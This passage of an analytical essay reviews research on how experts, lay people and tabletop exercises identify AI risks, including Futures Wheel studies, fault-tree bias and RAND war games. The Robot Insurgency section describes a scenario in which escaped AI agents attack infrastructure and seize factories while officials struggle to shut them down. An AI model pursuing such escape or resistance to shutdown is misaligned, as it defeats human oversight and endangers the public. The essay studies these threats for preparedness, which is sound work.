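Fröhling and colleagues also interviewed seven specialists, whom they call domain leaders, for 45 to 90 minutes each. Their fields included child-computer interaction, death studies, bioethics and palliative care, and four of them were doctoral students. They sorted a list of risks by likelihood and impact, without knowing where the risks came from, and then said what was missing. They added 19:

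| Product | Risks added by the leaders |
|---|---|
| Toy | Children develop new kinds of feelings and attachment; generations find it harder to communicate; disclosures of abuse never reach an adult; children grieve when a product breaks or its maker discontinues it; mass production harms the environment; some cultures resist a toy that interests girls in science |
| Griefbot | Griefbots take over funeral arrangements and legal steps; people stop seeking help from one another; criminals use data about a death for blackmail; people talk less about death; shallow or exploitative mourning becomes normal; open-ended uses make the effects unpredictable |
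| Death App | Dying becomes a commercial transaction; women or other groups suffer gendered harms; eugenics becomes normal; governments use the app against vulnerable people; black and grey markets grow; policy debates overlook everyday experience of dying; a separate death industry escapes healthcare oversight |

Several of these risks are specific enough to suggest a safeguard. If children grieve when a company shuts down their toy, the company could warn parents in advance or keep the toy working without its servers. If blackmailers want a griefbot's records, its operator could store fewer of them. The environmental risk is also one that the agents and both groups of people had missed.

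Not all 19 additions were new to the study. Doctors and nurses using AI had already listed underground assisted dying, which is close to the black and grey markets. The agents had listed coercion of vulnerable people, though without naming governments as the cause. Two other additions are not really threat models. The unpredictability of griefbots is a reason risks are hard to foresee, and the complaint about policy debates is a criticism of how people discuss the subject.

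The leaders' knowledge probably helped, but they also had a different task. The 84 participants had started with a blank wheel, while the leaders could build on an existing list, talk to an interviewer and respond to a direct request for gaps. Researchers would have to give lay people the same list and interview to find out how much of the difference came from expertise.

### Estimating what both groups missed

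The overlap between two lists can give a rough idea of how many risks are on neither. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch. If two-thirds of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about two-thirds of the fish.

Suppose experts list 20 risks, lay people list 15, and 10 are on both lists. The experts found 10 of the lay people's 15, or two-thirds, so their 20 risks may be two-thirds of the total. The formula is:

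total = (experts' risks × lay people's risks) / shared risks = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

The two lists contain 25 different risks between them (20 + 15 − 10), so an estimated five remain unseen.

This works only if the groups find risks independently and every risk is about equally easy to find. Neither is likely if both groups follow the same news and watch the same films. Suppose there are 60 risks, 12 of them famous. The experts list all 12 and eight obscure ones. The lay people list ten of the famous risks and five obscure ones that the experts missed. The lists again have 20 and 15 entries with 10 in common, so the formula still gives a total of 30. That would leave only five risks unseen, but there are actually 35. The lists look nearly complete because they overlap so much on the famous risks.

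The estimate will instead be too high if experts concentrate on data security and lay people on friendship, because the two groups will then have fewer risks in common than independent groups would.

The toy shows how much depends on the matching. Here is the result for the two lists of seven:

| Risks counted as shared | Estimated total | Different risks listed | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
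| 1 | 49 | 13 | 36 |
| 2 | 24.5 | 12 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 16.3 | 11 | 5.3 |

Counting one pair differently can more than double the estimated number of unseen risks. If the lists shared no risks, the formula would give no answer. The leaders then added six risks for the toy that appear on neither list, so the lowest estimate was already too low. The calculation is still useful as a warning, because if two short lists barely overlap, there are probably many more risks to find. However, a large overlap is not good evidence that the search is finished.

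The agents' results should be read with the same caution. The number of distinct risks they produced levelled off after about 20 runs, but they could still have missed some, because every run used the same model and instructions. Environmental harm, for example, was almost entirely absent. GPT-5 generated about 50% more consequences per run than GPT-4.1 mini but had the same gap. More runs mostly showed which risks this source tended to repeat. A different source may add more, and a later study gave similar teams of agents different starting lists.

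### Which experts, and which products?

The study compares lay people with teachers, psychologists, nurses and software workers. These experts knew the setting in which people would use a product, but their jobs didn't require them to study how AI systems fail or how somebody might misuse them to cause mass harm. The specialists on the 2026 Delphi panel might have written quite different lists. Recruiting through Prolific may also have affected the results. It let the researchers select people by occupation, but paid online participants may not be typical of their professions, or may spend less time on the exercise than on a decision at work.

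Because the participants worked alone, nobody could dominate a discussion or influence other people's ideas, which makes the overlap easier to interpret. But they also couldn't build on each other's ideas, as a teacher might by adding the next step to a parent's story. Workshops rely on that kind of exchange, so their participants might find risks that these individuals did not.

The choice of products limits the results most. The researchers wanted products that could plausibly have systemic effects, were at clearly different stages of development, differed from one another, and already featured in public debate. All four give personal support to someone who is lonely, curious, grieving or considering death. None runs a power grid, designs viruses or carries out long tasks without supervision. Given these products, it is unsurprising that nobody's list describes an AI system escaping human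 control, and we can't infer from the lists who would think of that risk. Fröhling and colleagues acknowledge that they studied risks from particular uses and left out risks from the underlying model's capabilities. A test of catastrophic threat models could use the same wheel with a product such as an AI system that runs biology experiments, and compare lay people with biosecurity specialists.

### Rating the same 71 scenarios

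A much larger study also gave experts and the public the same task, but it was a rating task. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 119 academic AI experts, mostly from Germany, and 1,100 members of the German public in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. A peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in *AI & Society* in 2026.

The survey used 71 short statements about what AI will do or be in ten years, such as "creates many jobs" or "destroys humanity". Each participant rated 15 of them, chosen at random, on how likely, risky and beneficial each one was, and how positive or negative it was overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

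On average, experts thought the statements more likely to come true (25 against 13), less risky (19 against 35) and more beneficial (15 against −5). Their overall judgment was slightly negative (−4), and the public's was more so (−20). But experts did not see less risk everywhere:

| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
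| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| decides on medical treatments | 47 | 30 | 13 | 46 |
| is misused by criminals | 91 | 68 | 78 | 68 |
| independently writes news | 81 | 56 | 70 | 50 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 67 | 13 | 62 | 38 |

Experts saw more risk than the public did in crime, automated news and discrimination, and less in medical decisions and loss of control. The figures for individual statements are rough because only about 25 experts rated each statement.

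The researchers also estimated how much perceived risk and benefit counted towards a person's overall judgment of AI. Among experts, the weight on benefit was 0.62 and on risk −0.20, so benefit counted about three times as much as risk. Among the public, the weights were 0.70 and −0.36, so benefit counted about twice as much. If two members of the public saw the same benefits in AI but one saw 10 points more risk, that person's overall judgment would typically be 3.6 points lower, compared with 2 points lower for an expert.

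That result compares people with one another. When Brauner and colleagues compared the statements instead, the weights on risk were almost identical (−0.48 for experts and −0.50 for the public), meaning that a riskier scenario lowered both groups' opinion of it by about the same amount. The finding that experts discount risk more heavily therefore depends on the comparison.

Neither analysis can show that the groups had different threat models, because participants couldn't add statements to the list or explain how anything would happen. The researchers had compiled the list from expert workshops and earlier research. As on the Delphi panel, one score can cover several pathways. When rating the statement that humans can no longer control AI, one person may imagine a system that copies itself to other computers, and another an office where nobody can overrule the software. Two people could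 also imagine the same events and score them differently. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that they know little about the reasons behind the ratings.

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* found the American public far more concerned than experts about the growing use of AI. The two groups held more similar views on regulation, corporate responsibility, and concerns about bias and misinformation.

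Interviews are better at bringing out threat models because people can explain what worries them. Brauner and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Jensen and others, who interviewed 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts. Both groups said AI systems reflect the values and biases of the people who make them, and participants worried about AI's hidden workings, the pursuit of profit and growing inequality. A large survey could collect similar evidence by asking participants to choose the statement they rated most dangerous and describe step by step how it would come true.

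## Does the starting material matter more than who takes part?

Experts and lay people who did the same Futures Wheel exercise listed about the same number of risks. When other researchers gave similar people different starting material, the answers changed, sometimes considerably.

### Why the car won't start

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Their tree, for a car that won't start, had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems".

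Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe how college students imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused. Some students saw the whole diagram and others saw one with three branches missing. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover all possibilities. Students who noticed the gap should have moved the missing delays to "all other problems". The researchers later repeated the exercise with professional mechanics:

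| Delays per 100 blamed on | Students, full diagram | Students, three branches missing | Mechanics, full diagram | Mechanics, three branches missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | 9.6 | 22.9 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Starting system, ignition and mischief | 39.0 | Not shown | 38.1 | Not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 21.5 |

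Because their diagram was missing three branches, the students should have attributed 46.8 delays (39.0 + 7.8) to "all other problems". They attributed 14 to it, and most of the rest to the battery and the fuel system. Another group of students, whose diagram lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, attributed 22.7 to "all other problems" when the correct figure was 61.1.

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, almost as insensitive as the students. The mechanics did a little better than that suggests, moving 41 per cent of the missing delays to "all other problems", compared with 16 per cent for the students who saw the same diagram. Only 29 mechanics took part, so the difference is uncertain, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about a subject still made the error,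 though a smaller one.

Knowledge also affected how many delays people blamed on the battery, nearly as much as removing branches from the diagram did. Mechanics who saw the full diagram blamed the battery for 41 delays, about 15 more than the students did. Removing branches raised the students' figure by about 17.

In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the overall chance of a car failing to start was lower. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), a reprint of the original paper, reports that splitting one branch into two made it seem more important. A list of AI risks with four headings for fraud and one for loss of control could similarly make fraud seem more important, although the Delphi panel rated each risk separately and didn't divide a fixed total among them.

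Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the error. People may not think of the missing causes, may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or may trust that whoever drew the diagram included everything important. In a workshop, better definitions would help with unclear headings, a warning that the list is incomplete would help with misplaced trust, and people who don't think of the missing causes would need some other prompt. But the students had been warned that the list was incomplete and still made the error, so trust is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

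The experiment shows that people overestimate how complete a list is, which may discourage them from looking further. It doesn't show what they would have found, because the students and mechanics only rated causes and nobody asked them to add any.

### Two lists about the same chatbot

Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) did ask people to look further in an experiment on AI risks. For *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, they recruited 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, and put them in 11 teams of three or four. Each team read a short, randomly assigned report listing 20 risks of a chatbot companion, then did a Futures Wheel.

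Five teams received risks that 45 "AI practitioners" had written in earlier workshops, although a fifth of the 45 were students and only 60 per cent worked in or studied computing, AI or data science. The other six teams received risks from simulated stakeholders. A language model played five roles, such as developer and regulator, and in each role named other people the chatbot would affect. The model then played those people too, including a parent and a pharmacist, and each one was shown the risks raised by its neighbours in a network before writing its own.

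| Average risks per team | Practitioners' list | Simulated stakeholders' list |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |
| First round | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second round | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third round | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Human-computer interaction | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| AI system safety failures and limitations | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Privacy and security | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The abstract gives a slightly different impression from the results. It lists systemic, human-computer interaction and environmental risks as the main gains. But the results combine environmental with socioeconomic harm, so they don't show whether environmental risks came up more often. "Systemic" is not one of the categories, and that claim seems to rest on the larger number of second- and third-round consequences. The abstract also omits the widest gap, which was in safety failures, and the one category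 in which the practitioners' list did better.

Some of these differences closely match differences between the starting lists. The practitioners' list begins with hacks and data breaches and later mentions privacy, while the simulated stakeholders' list has no security or privacy risks. The simulated stakeholders' list has ten technical risks, compared with six on the practitioners' list. The ten include missed signs of a crisis and a system that stops working under heavy use. The same list also mentions staff who fear losing their jobs. The teams apparently came up with risks similar to the ones they had just read.

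The lists also differed in wording. One of the practitioners' risks is "Possibilities of scams". A typical risk on the other list is "Users could misunderstand medication advice and take medicine incorrectly." It's much easier to say what happens next in the second, because it already includes a person and an event. That might explain why the teams were even in the first round and diverged afterwards. If so, an editor could have improved the practitioners' list by writing fuller sentences, without any simulation.

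The comparison had five teams on one side and six on the other, so one or two productive teams could account for much of the gap. Zhou and colleagues report no significance test for it. They also used only one list from each source, and a different 20 of the practitioners' 244 risks might have worked better.

The evidence that the simulated stakeholders' risks were more novel is even weaker. Raters scored only the risks that matched one a practitioner had written, so a risk that no practitioner had thought of couldn't count. The parent's risk got the top score for novelty. It was that people rely too much on the chatbot and fail to develop real relationships, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge earlier research had described.

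Bogucka and Quercia also co-wrote the Futures Wheel study that compared experts with lay people, and Quercia co-wrote the study that supplied the practitioners' risks. An independent group should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

### Effects that outlast the list

Copying from a list is a fairly small problem, because researchers can delete the copies. An older experiment at Google suggests that starting material can also change how people look for harms. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) studied 42 employees who wrote prompts for language models, half of them software engineers. Each spent up to ten minutes listing the harms that an email summariser could cause. They then considered a toxic-comment detector, this time with one of three aids, and finally listed harms from an article summariser with no help.

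One aid, Farsight, showed news reports about AI incidents. It also used a language model to generate a branching diagram of possible uses, the people affected and the harms to them. The second, Farsight Lite, was a simpler version. The third was a document that combined Microsoft's guide to harm modelling with an academic list of 20 categories of harm.

People who had used Farsight named 2.42 more harms in the last exercise than in the first, and those who had used Farsight Lite named 3 more. Those who had used the document named 0.14 fewer, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it had tired some of them. The average ratings of the harms' likelihood and severity didn't change significantly, but the raters agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance, so they could easily have missed a change in quality.

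Most participants had begun by asking how the software could fail. Afterwards, more of them began by asking who would use it and for what. The document had a weaker version of this effect, and some people said its categories gave them a mental checklist. It seems to have changed their approach without making their lists longer.

Farsight also helped people combine ideas. It suggested to one participant that online moderators might use the toxicity detector, and that hate groups might use it to find recruits. The participant combined these suggestions and wrote that moderators could receive death threats from hate groups who felt censored. Deleting copied risks would not remove this one, because Farsight had not shown it, but it would be unfair to credit it entirely to the participant.

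*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* describes a newer test, in which some teams could ask an AI assistant for help as they worked. In ten workshops in 2025, 54 people considered a chatbot companion or a system for allocating donor kidneys. The researchers report that teams with the assistant produced 48 per cent more "impacts" for the chatbot and 22 per cent more for the kidney system (41 per cent by the counts in their table). Impacts include benefits and remedies as well as risks. Risks alone increased much less, from 80 to 96 for the chatbot and from 42 to 46 for the kidney system. Each workshop tested a different combination of product, brainstorming method and AI help, so a single talkative team could have produced either difference.

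In those workshops, the risks the assistant suggested mostly concerned what the model could or couldn't do, while the risks people came up with themselves were more systemic and longer-term. Zhou and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that AI-generated material led people towards systemic risks. Both findings can be right, because the assistant and the simulated stakeholders had different instructions. The timing differed too, since Zhou's teams read their list before they started, while many workshop participants preferred to use up their own ideas before asking the assistant. One participant admitted that the team became "less critical of what the tool said" when time was short.

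### Talking costs ideas

When studies use different participants, they often also differ in whether people work alone or in a group. Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed in 1957 that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. A fair test compares a group with the same number of people working separately, pooling their lists and counting any repeated idea once. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, found 22 such experiments. In 18, the people working alone produced more ideas. The other four, which all used groups of two, found no difference. The results for quality were less consistent.

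Diehl and Stroebe then ran four experiments to find out why. Most of the loss came from taking turns. While one person speaks, the others may forget an idea, decide it no longer fits, or lose their train of thought. The experiments also tested whether group members leave the work to others. Schoolboys in Tübingen produced more ideas when they expected a personal assessment, but those in groups still produced far fewer than those working alone. Making people nervous about evaluation reduced the number of ideas they had alone, but a further experiment gave little reason to think that fear of criticism explained the difference between groups and individuals.

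So if experts answer a survey alone and lay people meet in groups, the lay people will probably produce fewer ideas per person, even if they know just as much. Groups that mix experts and lay people may have another problem. Diehl and Stroebe describe a 1969 study by Collaros and Anderson in which people had the fewest ideas, and felt most inhibited, when they believed that everyone else in the group had brainstorming experience. A retired bookseller in a group of software engineers might hold back for the same reason.

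Workshops can still include discussion. *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups* (2010), a review of three decades of research, found that other people's ideas can stimulate new ones if nobody has to wait for a turn to speak. Participants could write alone first, then pass their sheets around and add to them. The review also found that people choosing among ideas prefer feasible ones to original ones, so organisers who want unusual risks should keep everything the participants wrote, including what a group votes not to discuss.

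### Separating the people from the task

Zhou et al. and Wang et al. each assigned material at random to similar people, and the material appears to have changed the results. Some of the risks that other studies credit to lay participants may therefore come from the cards, products and questions organisers gave them. But neither experiment can show that participants matter less than material, because neither compared different kinds of people. The example of the mechanics and students shows that knowledge can matter a great deal.

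An experiment to settle this would vary both the starting material and the participants. Researchers would recruit experts and lay people and randomly give each person a blank page, a list written by experts or a list written by lay people. They would use several lists from each source, all equally long and edited into the same style. Everyone would work alone before any discussion. Fröhling and colleagues came close by giving some experts and some lay people optional help from AI, but those participants chose what to ask, so they didn't all see the same material.

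People who didn't know which group each answer came from would then remove copied risks, match the remaining pathways and measure how far the groups overlap. Suppose lay people and experts who started from the same list share 60 per cent of their pathways, while two groups of lay people who started from different lists share 30 per cent. The starting material would matter more than who took part. If the percentages were reversed, the participants would matter more.

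The experiment would have to be much larger than the existing ones. If teams with the same material typically vary by about five risks, researchers would need about 17 teams in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference of five. Two kinds of participant and three kinds of starting material make six conditions, or about 100 teams. Participants would work alone at first, and 100 individuals might be enough for that part if their results varied to a similar degree. A university department could afford a study of that size.

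## What do tabletop exercises reveal about AI crises?

A tabletop exercise can show how players would respond to a catastrophe and whether their response would create new dangers. Because the scenario supplies the catastrophe, an exercise about runaway AI agents can't show that its players would have thought of that risk themselves.

Much of the published evidence comes from RAND, an American research organisation whose "Day After" method is older than the current concern about AI. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, researchers first used the method to study nuclear proliferation, then ran a version about information warfare six times in the first half of 1995. That version was about a conflict at the turn of the century between Iran and the United States and its allies. RAND has since run a series about AI. Girven, a member of the team behind it, counted 52 sessions in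 about a year, using nine scenarios, including Cyber Surprise. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total in the hundreds.

### Inside the Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions that RAND held over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each of the 50 players represented the interests of an assigned office on the National Security Council but didn't have to imitate whoever held it.

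The exercise's first turn begins with 26 people dead in Los Angeles. Somebody has attacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the computers that run water and power systems, and reports of similar attacks are arriving from around the world. An expert briefs the players and answers their questions. The players then discuss who might be responsible, how the country should respond, and how it could prevent another attack.

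In the second turn, the players learn that the attackers were escaped AI agents with unknown aims, which are now taking control of factories. The players reconsider their earlier advice and recommend what to do next. In two of the sessions, they also did some "backcasting", working backwards from a crisis to what could have prevented it or limited the damage.

In the first turn, the players' advice depended mostly on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, especially in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. These responses conflicted, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

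Players therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever the attacker was. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

They also found much that the government couldn't do. All four groups wanted to shut down vulnerable machines, but doubted that anyone could do so selectively. The government would have to know which machines were in use and reach the companies that made or ran them, including some abroad. It would also need a switch that still worked after an attacker took over a machine's software. In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the rogue agents, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable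 electronics over a wide area.

### What the players added to the script

Smith and colleagues compiled lists of issues, capabilities and plans that are useful to governments preparing for an AI crisis, but the lists don't separate the players' ideas from the designers'. The table presents some of the results as threat models and shows which part of each came from the script.

| What could go wrong | What the script supplied | Groups that discussed the issue |
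|---|---|---|
| The United States blames China for an attack by rogue AI, and the two countries move towards war | An unknown attacker, and military options against suspected states | All four |
| A hostile state takes advantage while the government is busy | Suspicion of several states | Number not reported |
| An emergency shutdown harms the people it should protect | Shutdown as an option | All four discussed shutdowns |
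| Frightened civilians destroy machines that the country needs to end the crisis | Dangerous robots and vehicles | Two |
| The agents compromise telecommunications, so nobody can coordinate a response | Agents spreading through digital systems | One |

A plain description of the attack would leave out all five pathways, and each has its own remedy. For example, better cyberdefences wouldn't stop a false accusation, but a private channel to Beijing might. All four groups wanted such a channel for this kind of crisis.

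The players' clearest contribution was the idea of civilians taking action, which doesn't appear in RAND's summary of the script. Some players thought people should help by destroying machines that could pose a risk. Others replied that vigilantes might wreck valuable systems and make the damage worse. The players didn't settle the argument, but they agreed that the government would need to tell people clearly what to do.

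Only one group raised the communications problem, but Smith and colleagues sensibly kept it on their list. It threatens most of the other plans, since officials can't organise a shutdown with hundreds of companies if the telephones don't work. A study that averaged the groups' views might have lost it.

False accusation has the largest potential consequences, but it is an old problem, and officials could have learned most of the lesson about it without a scenario about AI. The Republic of Agora (2025) reproduces a report on war games about cyberattacks in which players also responded more slowly and tentatively when they were unsure whether a government was responsible. One player wanted to "stall for time, yet take forceful action".

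AI does change one part of the problem, because the suspects now include an attacker with no territory, government or known demands. Deterrence works by threatening something the other side values, and the players had no idea what the agents valued. The usual remedy for a cyberattack by a state, a credible threat of retaliation, would therefore be unavailable in this version of the pathway. The players asked for research into a rogue AI's motives and psychology, partly so that they could try to communicate with it.

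Most of the findings RAND published are lessons about preparedness, such as that the government has no quick way to analyse an AI agent. A missing capability is not a threat model by itself, but it is often a step in one. For example, the government might mobilise against China because it cannot quickly analyse an AI agent, and that could end in far more deaths than the original attack.

Expert lists cover people's responses to an AI crisis less. The 24 headings that the Delphi panel rated mostly concern what AI systems, their makers and their users do. One heading covers governance failure, but it concerns regulation and oversight that lag behind AI, not officials who react quickly and wrongly. So the exercise adds no new category of risk, but it does add pathways within known categories, nearly all of them at the point where people respond.

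Some of this contribution may have come from RAND's analysts. Notetakers recorded both the needs that players stated and those that the discussion only implied. Analysts later decided which judgments had mattered most, so two people reading the same notes could produce different lists.

### Other crises, and officials in other countries

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six sessions of another RAND scenario, in which players faced no attack, unlike those in Robot Insurgency. The sessions began with intelligence reports of a $200 billion Chinese programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announced that it had passed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked the government for direct support.

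The players disagreed about how much it mattered to build AGI first. Those who believed the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. They also considered more seriously options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more likely. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

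All of them had to judge whether the technical claims were true. That suggests a crisis could develop even if AGI doesn't exist. A company exaggerates what its system can do, officials who can't check the claim believe that a permanent advantage is at stake, and they take steps that China reads as preparation for conflict. Predd and colleagues don't set out this sequence, but each step follows from something the players said about their own reasoning. The sequence would fall under "competitive dynamics" on the Delphi panel's list, but to prevent it officials would need their own way to test the company's claim, since safer releases wouldn't stop it.

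The players' remedies could also create risks. Players often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they saw opportunities to give companies access to sensitive or even classified data. A company that holds government secrets as well as the most advanced AI is a more attractive target for spies.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these published exercises, with ten sessions. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to design, a pandemic follows, and several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players debated whether AI worsens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and whether the government should restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. They also weighed security against scientific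 and commercial progress.

Participants most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning. This finding is about preparedness. Early warning would also help against a natural virus, and a health official could have asked for it in a scenario without AI. The more unusual element, a race for weapons set off by an accident, was already in the script.

European officials faced a different kind of crisis in the exercises that Shamir and colleagues ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Criminals used a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the officials played cabinet ministers whose government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer. In the second turn, a rival released the open weights of an equally capable model with few safety constraints. Anyone could now download and run that model, so any influence the government had over the first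 developer no longer helped.

Shamir and colleagues found that the players spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis at all, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. The players also depended on the developer's account of its model's risks. Acting against the company would mean admitting a failure of governance and damaging a national asset.

That conflict of interest is worth adding to any list of risk pathways that covers only companies and criminals. A government invests in an AI company, the company's product starts to cause harm, and ministers delay because they would share the blame. The designers created the conflict by building the investment into the scenario, but the players worked out some of its consequences. The players also saw that a government that funds a developer or buys its products can demand information in return. American players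 in Two Moonshots had proposed similar support for AI companies, and they might have attached more conditions if they had played the European scenario first.

In all these exercises except, perhaps, the one about the virus, officials couldn't assess an AI system without relying on the company that built it. The finding is more convincing because it recurred when the country and scenario changed. However, the exercises share a method and an organiser, and their designers wrote an uncertain technical claim or an unknown attacker into each one. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) also recommends more AI expertise in government and more resilient infrastructure, but it is another RAND report and recommends continuing to play war games, so it isn't fully independent confirmation.

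### Games about the race to build AI

RAND's players spend two hours responding to a crisis, while players in other games can cause one. In Intelligence Rising, players act for governments and AI companies that compete to develop more powerful systems, and the outcome depends on the players' choices. Gruetzemacher (2024) describes 43 games played over four years, beginning in 2020.

Teams regularly negotiated international agreements, which often proved fragile because someone defected. Blocs tended to form along national lines. Teams stole one another's model weights (the numbers that store what an AI system has learned), so cybersecurity strongly influenced who was ahead. Unexpected crises could also dramatically change the course of a game.

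Together, these patterns form a more detailed threat model than "an AI race leads to unsafe releases". In it, one country's company takes the lead at great expense, then a rival steals the weights and catches up almost overnight. The leader can no longer slow down for safety tests without falling behind, and an agreement to slow down together collapses because neither side trusts the other to comply. Security at the leading company would therefore improve safety even if its own model were harmless, and an agreement would need a way to detect cheating.

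The evidence for the patterns is weaker than a sample of 43 games would provide, because Gruetzemacher obtained them through a structured elicitation of three facilitators. The players produced the events, but the published findings are an expert elicitation. Facilitators see many games and can notice what a player in a single game would miss. However, they may remember games with a spectacular theft better than games without one, and knowing what the game is supposed to teach may influence what they report.

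The game's rules also affect what players do. Gruetzemacher identifies 12 recurring patterns and the game mechanic behind each, and acknowledges that the designers' biases affect the game. If stealing a model takes fewer resources than developing one, sensible players will steal. Real governments may face the same incentive, but the game assumes it, so it can't confirm it. Facilitators could test how much the rule matters by making theft require more resources in half of the games. If players still tried it nearly as often, the pattern would reflect their view of the race more than the rule.

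Games also helped shape *AI 2027*, a widely discussed forecast that the AI Futures Project, a research group, published in 2025 as its best guess about how AI might develop over the next few years. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The games came before the finished scenario, the reverse of RAND's order.

The scenario then became the basis of a tabletop exercise for other people. The organisers of the *AGI × Animals Wargame* played that exercise once without changes to understand how it worked, wrote an animal welfare scenario for a second run, and modified the game again before the session in Warsaw. Reusing a design in this way makes agreement between games less informative. If two exercises are based on the same story about a race between the United States and China, and both end with the great powers ignoring everyone else, their agreement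 is weaker evidence than the same result from two independent exercises.

### Do other players notice other things?

The Robot Insurgency sessions came close to a useful comparison of different players, since every group worked from nearly the same script. One group was made up of 11 current and former officials. Another had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. But Smith and colleagues report how many groups raised a point without saying which ones, so readers can't tell whether the officials or the junior analysts thought of vigilantes or broken telephones. RAND could answer that question from its existing notes.

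Across the four sessions, only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials. The rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, whom RAND chose for their familiarity with AI and AI policy. No group was made up of people who run hospitals or water companies, although the players spent much of their time worrying about both.

The *AGI × Animals Wargame* showed campaigners a problem that RAND's officials had seen from the government side. Animal movement leaders met in Warsaw and played governments, AI companies, farming businesses, funders, the media and advocates for four rounds over three hours. Great-power politics and shocks to the food supply repeatedly overrode efforts to help animals. Mass mobilisation, one of the movement's standard tactics, struggled against political crackdowns by governments that feared unrest and war.

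When two of the Robot Insurgency groups discussed the public, they wanted to prevent panic and guide people's behaviour. For the campaigners, this official concern was an obstacle to protest. Their version adds a pathway in which AI increases international tension, governments restrict dissent, and groups without power lose their means of objecting to anything, including how governments use AI. The remedy would be legal protection for protest during an emergency, which isn't among RAND's capabilities and plans. Some of RAND's players did, however, raise civil rights when they considered putting shutdown switches in many products.

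This is still poor evidence about the effect of changing the players, because the Warsaw game also had a different plot, different roles and a different purpose. Campaigners who played Robot Insurgency might have talked about China as the other players did. The Warsaw organisers also describe their starting forecast as amateur.

Companies also worry about the public, but their concern is a revolt after a catastrophe. In October, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen in that case. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. They assumed that Democrats would gain strength in the November elections and move fast to shut down AI. They also expected that Congress would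 understand little about the technology, the economy would depend on AI spending, and nobody would be able to recall open-weight models.

The planning included worst-case exercises but focused mainly on educating members of Congress, so the companies could influence the laws politicians would turn to afterwards. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's exercises cover a range of scenarios and that it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

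These rehearsals also start with a catastrophe, and the added danger is the political reaction to it. Companies see that reaction as a threat to their business, but it can also harm everyone else if a hurried law shuts down useful systems or leaves dangerous ones alone. A sceptic would say that companies have an obvious interest in describing strict regulation as part of the disaster. Curi's account relies largely on unnamed insiders, so it shows what some of them were worried about but not what the exercises found.

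The European officials feared that a developer would tell them too little about its model, while the executives feared that legislators would understand too little to regulate it well. Both groups were describing the same gap in knowledge, but each attributed it to the other side.

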